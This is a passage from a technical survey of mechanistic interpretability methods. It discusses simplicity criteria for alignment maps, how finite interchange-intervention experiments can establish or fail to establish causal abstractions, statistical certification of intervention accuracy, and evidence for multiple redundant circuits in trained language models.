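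Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, makes this dependence part of the definition of an algorithm. He defines an algorithm as a graph of steps, where each step is an operation from a chosen set. He compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version takes remainders in a single step, and the other finds them by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse is not true, since a program could find remainders by some other method. The remainder version is shorter because it doesn't specify how to find remainders. Preferring short algorithms can therefore mean preferring less specific explanations.

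Researchers could agree on one language, but it isn't clear which they should choose. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) requires an explanation to be a program in a language that people can read, but says that the choice of language is subjective and differs between domains. One metric instead compares how much an intervention changes the complexity of the network's output with how much it changes the complexity of the explanation's output. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that different mechanisms can get identical results on this metric.

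### Accuracy against complexity for alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues list four remedies that researchers tried for overly powerful probes, none of which settled the debate. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for a probe's capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Pareto Probing* (2020), measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity directly. Voita and Titov (2020) used description length, and Burns and colleagues (2023) trained probes without labels.

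*Pareto Probing* calls a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe in the family is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier, and one can compare two representations by their frontiers. The paper also proposes a single score, the Pareto hypervolume, which for complexity and accuracy is the area the frontier encloses. The score is defined only if one sets an upper limit on complexity.

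Sutter and colleagues' results for alignment maps of different complexity amount to such frontiers. On the name task, the most complex map scores nearly the same on the trained and untrained 410-million-parameter models, but the two models' frontiers differ clearly, so comparing only the highest scores would miss the difference.

But more than one map can lie on the frontier. If a linear map has an IIA of 0.95 and a nonlinear one has an IIA of 1, both are Pareto optimal. The area has a further problem, because the theorem implies that every algorithm it covers reaches an IIA of 1 at some level of complexity. Algorithms therefore differ only at lower levels, and how much those differences affect the area depends on the maximum complexity the researcher chooses.

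The ranking of maps by complexity is also open to dispute. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a parallel debate in neuroscience, where researchers commonly fit linear maps from brain activity to the features of a model. Some critics think that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive.

Sutter and colleagues mention that Arora and colleagues (2024) applied the check for memorisation to causal abstraction too. Similarly, the experiment in which a map made Llama's carry change a sum by any number from 1 to 9 tested whether the map could also fit a target that no sensible algorithm has. Such checks can show that a family of maps is too flexible, but they don't determine which of the remaining maps is right.

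### A price in bits

Minimum description length replaces the frontier with a single number. It compares models by the length of a message that first describes the model $M$ and then the data $D$ with the model's help:

$$L(D)=L(M)+L(D\mid M).$$

This is called a two-part code. A complex model makes the first part longer, so it has to shorten the second by at least as much.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer after each of 1,000 interchange interventions. We want to send these answers to someone who has the network and the pairs of inputs but doesn't know the algorithm. We send an alignment map. The receiver uses it to carry out the interventions on the network, and we then point out the cases where the network's answer differs from the algorithm's. If a linear map has an IIA of 0.95, there are 50 such cases, and locating them costs about

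$$1000\left(0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}+0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95}\right)\approx 286\text{ bits}.$$

A nonlinear map with an IIA of 1 needs no corrections, so it gives a shorter message only if its description is less than 286 bits longer than the linear map's. The table shows how this limit grows with the number of outcomes if the linear map's IIA stays at 0.95.

| Intervention outcomes | Allowance in bits | Extra parameters at 16 bits each | Extra parameters at 8 bits each |
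|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 286 | 17 | 35 |
| 100,000 | about 28,600 | about 1,790 | about 3,580 |
| 1,280,000 | about 366,600 | about 22,900 | about 45,800 |

The last row uses the number of interventions on which Sutter and colleagues trained their maps for the equality task. A nonlinear map with 5,000 extra parameters of 16 bits would lose by a wide margin in the first two rows and win easily in the third. In ordinary statistics, data are scarce and noisy, so it makes sense for more data to justify a more complex model. Here, 1,000 inputs provide a million pairs of base and source, so which map wins may depend on how many pairs the researcher chooses to run.

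Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) avoid this dependence in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They argue that someone explaining a network has its exact description and doesn't have to infer it from noisy data. They therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, instead of adding the two parts of the message together. In the example, a minimum IIA of 0.95 would select the linear map and a minimum of 0.96 would select the nonlinear one, however many interventions we ran. The user has to choose this minimum, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity also depends on the goals and abilities of the person who wants the explanation.

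The choice of code matters even more than the amount of data. Consider the map from the theorem's proof, which assigns a suitable hidden state to each new combination of base and source. If we send the map as a table, each entry has to specify at least which answer the state leads to, which takes about one bit per outcome. The linear map's corrections take only 0.286 bits per outcome, so the table is the longer description. But we could instead send a short program that builds the table. The program numbers the inputs, runs the algorithm to find the answer that each combination requires, and searches for an unused state from which the network gives that answer. Its length is that of the algorithm plus a fixed amount, regardless of the number of outcomes. With enough outcomes, the program is therefore shorter than the linear map and its corrections, even though the map it builds does the algorithm's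 computation in place of the network.

This difficulty affects probes less. No short program gives the part of speech of every word in a text, so a representation that contains this information can save many bits. But anyone who tests an algorithm already has a short program for the answers. To keep that program out of the map, the code has to assign it many bits, for example by allowing only maps of a certain form and adding bits for each parameter. This again requires an assumption about how networks encode their variables.

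Even counting the bits needed to encode a map's parameters would not have ruled out the false carry variable in Llama. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this variable with maps that have only three more parameters than a rotation, or 48 more bits at 16 bits per parameter. Rotations failed on this task, so the simplest map that passed, of those they tried, was spurious. If a rotation had been wrong on just 5% of the 1,000 test pairs, correcting its errors would have taken far more than 48 bits.

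### Why the simplest explanation should be true

The classic argument for simplicity comes from Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed giving each hypothesis $h$ a prior weight of $2^{-K(h)}$, so that each additional bit of description length halves the weight. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) cites this proposal and claims that the true causal description of data is always shorter than a false one. This claim is too strong, because when $X$ is Gaussian and $Y$ is a linear function of $X$ plus Gaussian noise, a model in which $Y$ causes $X$ has the same number of parameters and fits equally well.

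The simplest explanation of a network's computation may be wrong because training rewards correct answers, and an ordinary loss function does not penalize an extra step or a duplicate unit. For example, the schoolbook method for addition is short, but the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found suggests that language models add numbers in another way.

A network may not even have a short algorithm. Seiller calls an algorithm $A$ $f$-succinct for a program $P$ if

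$$\mathrm{size}(A)\le f(\mathrm{size}(P)),$$

where $f$ is a function that sets how much shorter the algorithm has to be. With $f(n)=\sqrt n$, for example, a program of size one million would need an algorithm of size at most 1,000. He connects this with Kolmogorov complexity and argues that we shouldn't expect a network with generic parameters to have such an algorithm. Trained parameters aren't generic, so the argument leaves open how many real networks have one.

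One argument for choosing the simplest explanation is that training may favour simple algorithms indirectly. If an algorithm needs only a few of a network's units, the other weights can take many values without affecting it. More settings of the weights then implement this algorithm, and training from a random start may be more likely to reach one of them. This is plausible but needs to be tested empirically. Any such effect would favour algorithms that are short when written in terms of weighted sums and ReLUs, which may not be short in a language that people find natural.

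*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that description length can favour one causal statement over another even when the data can't identify either. Gravitational acceleration, for example, is slightly different in Europe and Asia. A model should store two values instead of one only if the second saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to store. This is a good reason to prefer a description that reuses its parts. But a network might store two values when one would be enough, and an explanation of the network should then mention both.

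The best reply is that simple maps have fewer chances to fit by accident. There are at most $2^k$ maps with a description of exactly $k$ bits. Suppose that for each of them the network's answers after 1,000 interventions were unrelated to the algorithm's, so that they agreed as often as independent coin flips. The probability that at least one of these maps would reach an IIA of 0.95 is then at most

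$$2^k\cdot 2^{286-1000}=2^{k-714}.$$

A map that takes 600 bits to describe is thus very unlikely to do so well by luck, but the bound doesn't show this for one that takes 800. The bound therefore justifies some limit on complexity, provided the researcher fixes the code in advance. It gives little reason to prefer a map of 500 bits to one of 600, since luck is an unlikely explanation for either. It also doesn't protect against parasite features, because a map that finds one fits by really controlling the network's answers, not by luck.

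## What a finite set of interventions can establish

A map can fail on untested inputs even if it is simple enough to make an accidental fit unlikely. Researchers infer how the network computes in general from a finite number of interventions on a sample of inputs. Some of the resulting uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, but some remains no matter how many interventions of the same kind they run.

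### An abstraction that fails on the next input

Suppose an algorithm passes every interchange intervention on a network $N$ with a numerical output, for the inputs $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$. We can construct a second network that takes a counter $i$ as an additional input and computes

$$N^+(x,i)=N(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(i-n).$$

If the tested inputs have the counters 1 to $n$, the added unit is 0 in every run. $N^+$ therefore responds to all interventions on these inputs as $N$ does, and the algorithm, which ignores the counter, still has an IIA of 1. But on $(x^{(1)},n+1)$ the added unit is 1, and the output of $N^+$ is 1 higher than the algorithm's. We can add such a unit for any $n$, so no finite number of successful tests guarantees that the next test will succeed.

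Every inference from a sample has this problem, and nobody should expect a definition of abstraction to solve it. A smaller example is more troubling, because the explanation is already wrong about the inputs in the sample. Let a network have two binary inputs and compute

$$x_3=x_1,\qquad x_4=x_2,\qquad y=x_3.$$

The network's output depends on $x_1$ and not on $x_2$, but suppose the sample contains only (0,0) and (1,1). The candidate algorithm copies its only input $v_1$ into $v_2$, and $v_2$ into its output. We align $v_1$ with $x_2$ and $v_2$ with $x_3$. All values match in ordinary runs because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, and setting $x_3$ to 0 or 1 changes $y$ as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm is therefore a valid abstraction under this alignment, although it wrongly implies that $x_2$ determines the output. On the input (1,0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

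Interventions would have exposed the same mistake if it had occurred further inside the network. For example, if we had aligned $v_2$ with $x_4$, setting $x_4$ would have left $y$ unchanged. But interchange interventions do not change the inputs, and changing $x_1$ without $x_2$ would mean running the network on an input outside the sample.

The abstraction is correct for the two inputs, so one could keep it and add the condition $x_1=x_2$. Explanations with such conditions are often useful, since networks learn rules that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. The condition makes the predictions right, but it doesn't correct the claim about which input matters. Natural data contain many correlations like $x_1=x_2$. In "this dog" and "these dogs", for example, the determiner and the noun always agree in number, so sentences with only such subjects can't show which of the two words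 a language model uses to choose the verb form. More of these sentences wouldn't help, but a few with "the dog" and "the dogs" might.

### Testing maps on new names

Scoring a map on inputs kept out of training guards against memorisation only if the new inputs differ enough from the old ones.

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments on indirect object identification, the training and evaluation data shared names but no sentences. Nonlinear maps for untrained language models passed this test. An additional experiment used different names for training and evaluation, with interventions in layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Even a complex map could no longer align the model with the algorithm when the model's weights were random. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. The learned map therefore failed to generalise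 only for the untrained model, though their discussion cites the experiment as a case of such failure.

Sutter and colleagues suggest that success on the untrained model may depend on the overlap in names. This is plausible because a random network gives each name an unrelated vector, so a map may have to learn every name separately. A trained model probably represents the order of the names independently of the names themselves, and a map that uses this representation will work for new names.

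New items don't always make a test hard, though. In the equality task, almost every test intervention uses objects absent from the map's training data, yet maps for untrained networks still scored well. Equality follows the same rule across the whole input range, so a flexible map can learn to compare the objects itself. A better test would include cases that such a map would get wrong, such as numbers outside the training range.

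The test with new names also doesn't establish which algorithm the trained model uses. It distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, but the researchers tested only one algorithm. Another algorithm that predicts the same answers for the new names might have done equally well.

### Control tasks

Another way to find out whether a map performs the task itself is to give it a task that the network can't have learned. Hewitt and Liang introduced such control tasks for probes in 2019. If the real task is to predict parts of speech, the control gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For example,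 a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control is more selective than one that scores 97% and 92%, although it is slightly less accurate on the real task.

*CausalGym* (Arora et al., 2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, adapts this idea to interventions. Its control keeps the two classes of sentences but replaces the two correct continuations with arbitrary words. A map that can switch the model's output between "is" and "are" might also be able to switch it between, say, "river" and "seven". Whether the subject is singular or plural gives no basis for choosing between those words, so success on the control measures how well the map can steer the model towards any chosen output.

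If a map does as well on the control as on the real task, its score on the real task is poor evidence for the algorithm. A low score on the control is harder to interpret, because the control may be more difficult. Arbitrary words are usually improbable continuations, so a map may be unable to produce them even if its success on the real task comes from steering. For example, a parasite feature that steers along the model's own direction for verb number could pass the real task but fail the control, because the model may have no comparable direction for "river" and "seven".

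A control with arbitrary outputs also does not distinguish between two sensible algorithms. The rival algorithm is a better control for that, as it was in the networks Sutter and colleagues trained to use one of two formulas.

### Finding the inputs for which an abstraction holds

An average over all pairs of inputs can't show whether failures are scattered at random or occur for one kind of input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the parts of the input space in which an abstraction holds. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if the network and the algorithm agree no matter which of the algorithm's variables is copied from one input into the other, and in either direction.

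1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failures are due to the explanation.
2. Find an alignment by any standard method, such as DAS.
3. Run the interventions for all pairs and connect the pairs that are interchange-consistent. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs have a connection. Remove it and repeat if necessary.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, which tests whether the division holds beyond the sample.

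Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally hard in general, so Li and colleagues run a greedy search from each of the ten best-connected inputs and accept groups that are missing a few connections.

The first example is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to compute $y=(a\wedge b)\vee c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the results of comparing tokens. An algorithm with $y$ as its only variable had an IIA of about 0.78 at an early position. The search found two buckets of inputs, one with $a\wedge b=0$ and the other with $a\wedge b=1$. IIA was high within each bucket and low between them. We can explain this if the aligned direction contains only $c$. Copying it gives the network the source's value of $c$, written $c_s$, but leaves the base's $a\wedge b$ unchanged.

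| $a\wedge b$ in the base | $a\wedge b$ in the source | Output the algorithm requires | Output of the network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $c_s$ | $c_s$ | always |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $c_s$ | only if $c_s=1$ |
| 1 | 0 | $c_s$ | 1 | only if $c_s=1$ |

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and each is true half the time, $a\wedge b$ differs between base and source in 3/8 of pairs, and half of those have $c_s=0$. The expected IIA is therefore $1-3/16=0.8125$, close to the observed 0.78. The failures come from a missing variable, which a researcher could hardly have guessed from the IIA alone.

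Li and colleagues then added $a\wedge b$ to the algorithm, repeated the procedure, and found $a$ as a further variable. They conclude that the model uses $(a\wedge b)\vee c$ and not the equivalent $(a\vee c)\wedge(b\vee c)$. The buckets suggest the first formula, but a direct comparison would also require searching for $a\vee c$ and $b\vee c$ and showing that they fit worse.

High IIA within a bucket can be trivial. In the bucket with $a\wedge b=1$, the output is always 1, so an intervention that does nothing would also pass. In general, if we align the output variable with an idle unit, all inputs with the same answer form a perfect bucket. This weakens one of the other examples. Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS to search Llama 3.1 8B for a subspace that controls which language the model associates with a city. Overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within the English-speaking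 cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a patch with no effect would probably have produced similar buckets. The example shows where the abstraction fails but is weak evidence that it holds anywhere.

The experiment with Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. The prompt lists ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and the model has to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant event's position in the list, then looks up the name there. Only 24% of pairs were interchange-consistent under the intervention at layer 15. The best simple rule put the first three positions and the last one in the good bucket. For new inputs in that bucket, IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions. If the four positions are equally common, a patch with no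 effect would succeed in only about a quarter of cases. A classifier that used the model's internal features instead of the position reached an IIA of 98%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) had already found by hand that the hypothesis works best at the two ends of the list. The procedure recovered this pattern automatically and produced an explanation with a condition on its inputs. The model's behavior in the middle of the list needs another explanation.

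### Sampling error and the choice of interventions

An IIA measured on a sample also differs from the IIA over all the inputs and interventions that the researcher cares about. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts by making the second quantity explicit. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ a distribution of interventions, and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The target is

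$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

The choice of $\Pi$ can affect the score as much as the explanation does. Suppose an algorithm has ten variables and each intervention swaps each variable with probability $p$. If $p=0.1$, about 35% of the interventions swap nothing, and these succeed automatically if the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. An explanation that is right for half of the interventions that swap something would then score about 0.67. With $p=0.5$, it would score about 0.50.

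For $n$ independent draws, the average score $\hat\theta_n$ satisfies Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta_n-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, 1,000 interventions determine IIA to within 4.3 percentage points, and about 18,400 determine it to within one point. The million pairs formed from 1,000 inputs are not independent draws, because each input occurs in about 2,000 of them. A rare kind of input that is missing from the 1,000 will also be missing from every pair.

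The inequality also assumes that the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that hold simultaneously for all sample sizes. The simplest version replaces $\delta$ at step $n$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these error probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. After 1,000 interventions, the interval extends 9.5 points on each side instead of 4.3. A method that accounts for the observed variance reduced the number of interventions needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments.

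A researcher may also want to concentrate on suspected failures, which would normally bias the average. Asiaee mixes the target distribution with any other distribution $\tilde q$, chosen in the light of earlier results,

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q,$$

and multiplies each score by the weight $\Pi(I)/q(I)$, which can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Suppose an explanation fails on exactly 1% of interventions under $\Pi$, and the researcher sets $\alpha=0.5$ and lets $\tilde q$ pick only from these. About half of the runs will then fail, but each failure has a weight of about 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is still 1%. The researcher gets many examples of the failure without changing the claim.

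Asiaee applied these methods to abstractions of an image network and to circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small. He certified some high scores but found no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods. The guarantee covers the average over $\mathcal{D}$ and $\Pi$, so an explanation can meet it and still always fail on a rare kind of input. Even 300 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence.

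### Which claims finite experiments can certify

He and colleagues ask which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish at all. Let $\theta$ now stand for the true mechanism and consider a claim such as "this set of units carries the variable in more than 90% of interventions". A certificate is a rule that may stop the experiment at any time and assert the claim, and that asserts it with probability at most $\alpha$ if it is false. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false, $P^a_\theta$ the distribution of outcomes after intervention $a$, and $w_a$ the share of trials that the researcher spends on $a$. The information distance of the claim is

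$$D^*=\max_w\ \inf_{\theta'\in\mathcal{H}}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence per trial, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, for the true mechanism over another. $D^*$ is therefore the average evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, when the researcher divides the trials among the interventions as well as possible.

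He and colleagues prove that if $D^*=0$, no certificate accepts the claim with probability above $\alpha$, at any sample size. If $D^*>0$, a certificate that is sure to accept the claim eventually needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, and the best procedures approach this bound as $\alpha$ goes to 0. For the claim that a success rate is above 0.9, with $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is as follows.

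| True success rate | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 0.901 | 0.0000056 | about 540,000 |
| 0.9 | not applicable | the claim is false |

If the distance to the threshold is ten times smaller, testing the claim takes about a hundred times as much data, but enough data still settles it. When $D^*=0$, more data from the same experiment cannot help, and the researcher needs a different experiment. In one example, the researcher cannot observe two units of a noisy parity network. Recordings of the other units depend on these two only through the product of their reliabilities, where 0 means guessing and 1 means never making a mistake. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same distribution of recordings as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit to a fixed value removes the ambiguity.

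To check such claims against known answers, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report parity, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For every possible set of units, the researchers then replaced the units' values with those from another run and tested all 512 combinations of a base prefix, a source prefix and a common continuation. The smallest set that transferred the parity in more than 90% of cases had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

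They did the same for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and in five models of the same design that differ only in their random seed. For each model they chose the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 Small needed three heads to pass the 90% threshold, and the others needed two. Yet all six models solve at least 98.9% of examples. In each of the other five models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient.

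These results show that accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, since equally accurate networks have circuits of different sizes. Interventions may still determine the circuit of a single network, since the smallest sufficient set of heads was unique among the subsets tested in all six language models. That uniqueness depends on the threshold and on measuring size by the number of heads, and larger sets can also be sufficient. A difference in circuit size may mean little. During the training of one model, the best pair of heads crossed a threshold of 95% twice, so the circuit went from two heads to three and back, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

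Choosing the best circuit from many candidates introduces another error, because some candidates do well by luck on the prompts used to select them. He and colleagues set thresholds half a percentage point above what any candidate could really achieve. If they had tested every candidate on the same 100 prompts and relied on the best score, they would have wrongly concluded 38% of the time that a candidate met the threshold. With 2,000 prompts, they would still have done so 16% of the time. Their certificates, which correct for the number of candidates, accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials.

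The number of interventions needed to establish a claim also depends on its logical form. To show that some set of at most $k$ heads is sufficient, a researcher needs to find only one such set. He et al. certified 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. To show that no smaller set is sufficient, the researcher must rule out every smaller set, and ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. A claim that an explanation is unique also requires ruling out every alternative, so it is only as strong as the list of alternatives that the researcher excludes.

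None of this prevents a precisely measured result from being misinterpreted. If a map that makes Llama's supposed carry variable change a sum by an arbitrary number has a true success rate of 96.6%, the minimum number of interventions needed to certify a rate above 90% is only about 95. But a genuine variable and a parasite feature can produce the same results when an intervention copies only one coordinate, so $D^*$ is 0 for the claim that the model uses the variable, and more interventions of this kind would not change that. A different experiment, which also copied the second coordinate, exposed the false match.

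## Multiple circuits in trained language models

In each of the language models that He and colleagues tested, only one smallest set of attention heads was sufficient for the task. But a set of heads is a coarse description because it doesn't specify which components pass information to which. Researchers who look for circuits made of individual connections or neurons in trained models find many that work, as Méloux and colleagues did in toy networks. It is harder to tell whether these circuits use different algorithms or only different parts of the network.

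### Searching for circuits with little overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* mainly concerns GPT-2 Small. The researchers draw an edge between two components if the second reads what the first writes to the residual stream, which gives about 32,500 edges. To test a circuit, they keep its edges and set every other edge's contribution to zero. They call a circuit a sheaf if it still does the task. Many earlier methods instead fill the removed edges with activations from other inputs, which can preserve much of the original information.

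The search uses gradient descent. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and the search keeps the edge with probability $\sigma(l_e)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is low if the circuit gives the right answers, has few edges, and leaves behind edges that can't do the task by themselves. Once the search has found a circuit $R$, the researchers run it again with an added penalty for reusing the edges of $R$:

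$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges. The sum is the expected number of edges that the new circuit has in common with $R$.

For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, while the edges outside either circuit did so about 46% of the time. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. The researchers describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On the other tasks, which cover grammatical agreement and Python code, the overlap was 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracy was 91.3% to 100%. Without the penalty, circuits from different random starts overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%.

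The researchers then collected 20 circuits for the name task and found only 11 edges common to all of them. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, but the shared edges are better evidence for a common core than against one. Each circuit contains about 3% of the edges, so if the circuits were independent, a given edge would appear in all 20 with probability of about $10^{-31}$. The shared edges also survived a penalty designed to remove them, and by themselves they solve over 90% of the examples. Repeating the experiment with Pythia-160M gave a similar pattern, with 39 common edges and an average accuracy of about 80%.

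How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task overlapped by 6.4% when the loss rewarded only the right answer. This minimum overlap rose to 34% when the loss required circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. On the Python task, it rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. The stricter loss produced larger circuits, but the difference in size was too small to explain the increase. Much of the variation between circuits therefore comes from a lenient criterion, as it did with the toy networks.

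### A counting argument for many circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a theorem to explain why such circuits exist. The theorem assumes that, on a given prompt, each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's logits, which are its raw scores for the possible outputs. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its edges' vectors. There are so many possible sets of edges that some of them must have nearly equal sums.

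Suppose there is one prompt, and we measure only the difference between the logits of two names. Let 20 edges each contribute between −1 and 1 to this difference, and consider circuits with 10 edges. There are 184,756 such circuits, and their sums lie between −10 and 10. Rounded to the nearest 0.01, the sums can take only 2,001 values, so on average 92 circuits share each value. If one circuit gives the right name a higher logit by more than 0.01, the others with the same rounded sum also give it a higher logit.

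In general, let circuits have $s$ edges, let $B$ be the most that an edge can change any logit, and let $D$ be the number of prompts times the number of outputs. Rounding to multiples of $\delta$ gives at most

$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

possible results. If $\binom{|E|}{s}>K$, at least two circuits have the same result, so their sums differ by at most $\delta$ in every logit. A further count covers overlap. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one, so if enough circuits share a result, two of them must have little in common. The last step uses the model's decision margin. If the top logit leads by at least $\gamma$ and a circuit changes every logit by less than $\gamma/2$, the answer stays the same.

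The counting argument works poorly for realistic tasks because $K$ grows exponentially with $D$ (the paper calls the growth polynomial). In the example, a second prompt raises the number of possible results to about four million, far more than the number of circuits. The proof counts one edge per attention head and MLP layer, so GPT-2 Small has 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Since $K$ is at least $2^D$, the argument stops working by 78 prompts at the latest when each prompt has two outputs. The experiments use a finer graph with many more edges, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

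A more serious problem is that two circuits with the same rounded sum agree with each other but may both disagree with the model. The theorem avoids this by assuming that every circuit's logits are within $\delta$ of the full model's, which is most of what it is supposed to show. Its formal statement also assumes that there is a pair of circuits with matching effects and little overlap. The counting argument makes redundancy plausible in large networks, but the evidence for redundancy comes from the experiments.

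### Groups of neurons that each suffice

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, even in a language model. Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many neurons such a group needs. He selected groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

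His first experiment shows that the result can depend on the kind of intervention. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin, the right option's logit minus the wrong one's, by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, even when the right option in the other question had a different letter. The activations barely varied between questions, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation from the average of 0.12.

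The results of the two interventions are therefore consistent. Later layers rely on these neurons having roughly their usual values, so setting them to zero does damage, but the neurons seem to carry no information specific to the question. An interchange intervention would find no variable in them that distinguishes the tested questions. A sheaf has to work while everything outside it is zero, so it must supply such constant signals itself, and some of its edges may have nothing specifically to do with names.

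The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the main character and copied them into the run on the full question. This made "Simba" more probable than "Scar". The same kind of change occurred for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and never with random neurons. Often a few of the 12 neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

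Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model favored its answer by a smaller margin. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this boundary after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects roughly add up, which could explain the pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons can change the answer, so two groups with no neurons in common can each do it. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six.

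Two disjoint subsets that each suffice may be parts of one distributed signal rather than two mechanisms, with either part strong enough to change a close decision. Part of the effect also wasn't specific to the intermediate answer, since activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by about 85% to 92%. The counts are rough estimates because the experiments used at most 11 questions per model and intervened only at the last token.

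### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. In its word-copying task, a prompt contains five random words, then a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, with a mixture of all four as a fifth condition. They extracted circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the model's output probabilities. Three extractions per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

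The table shows the average overlap between circuits, measured as the share of edges in either circuit that are in both. The last two columns come from a test of whether a band's circuit contains anything that helps only with that band. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose.

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the circuit's own band | Gain on other bands |
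|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

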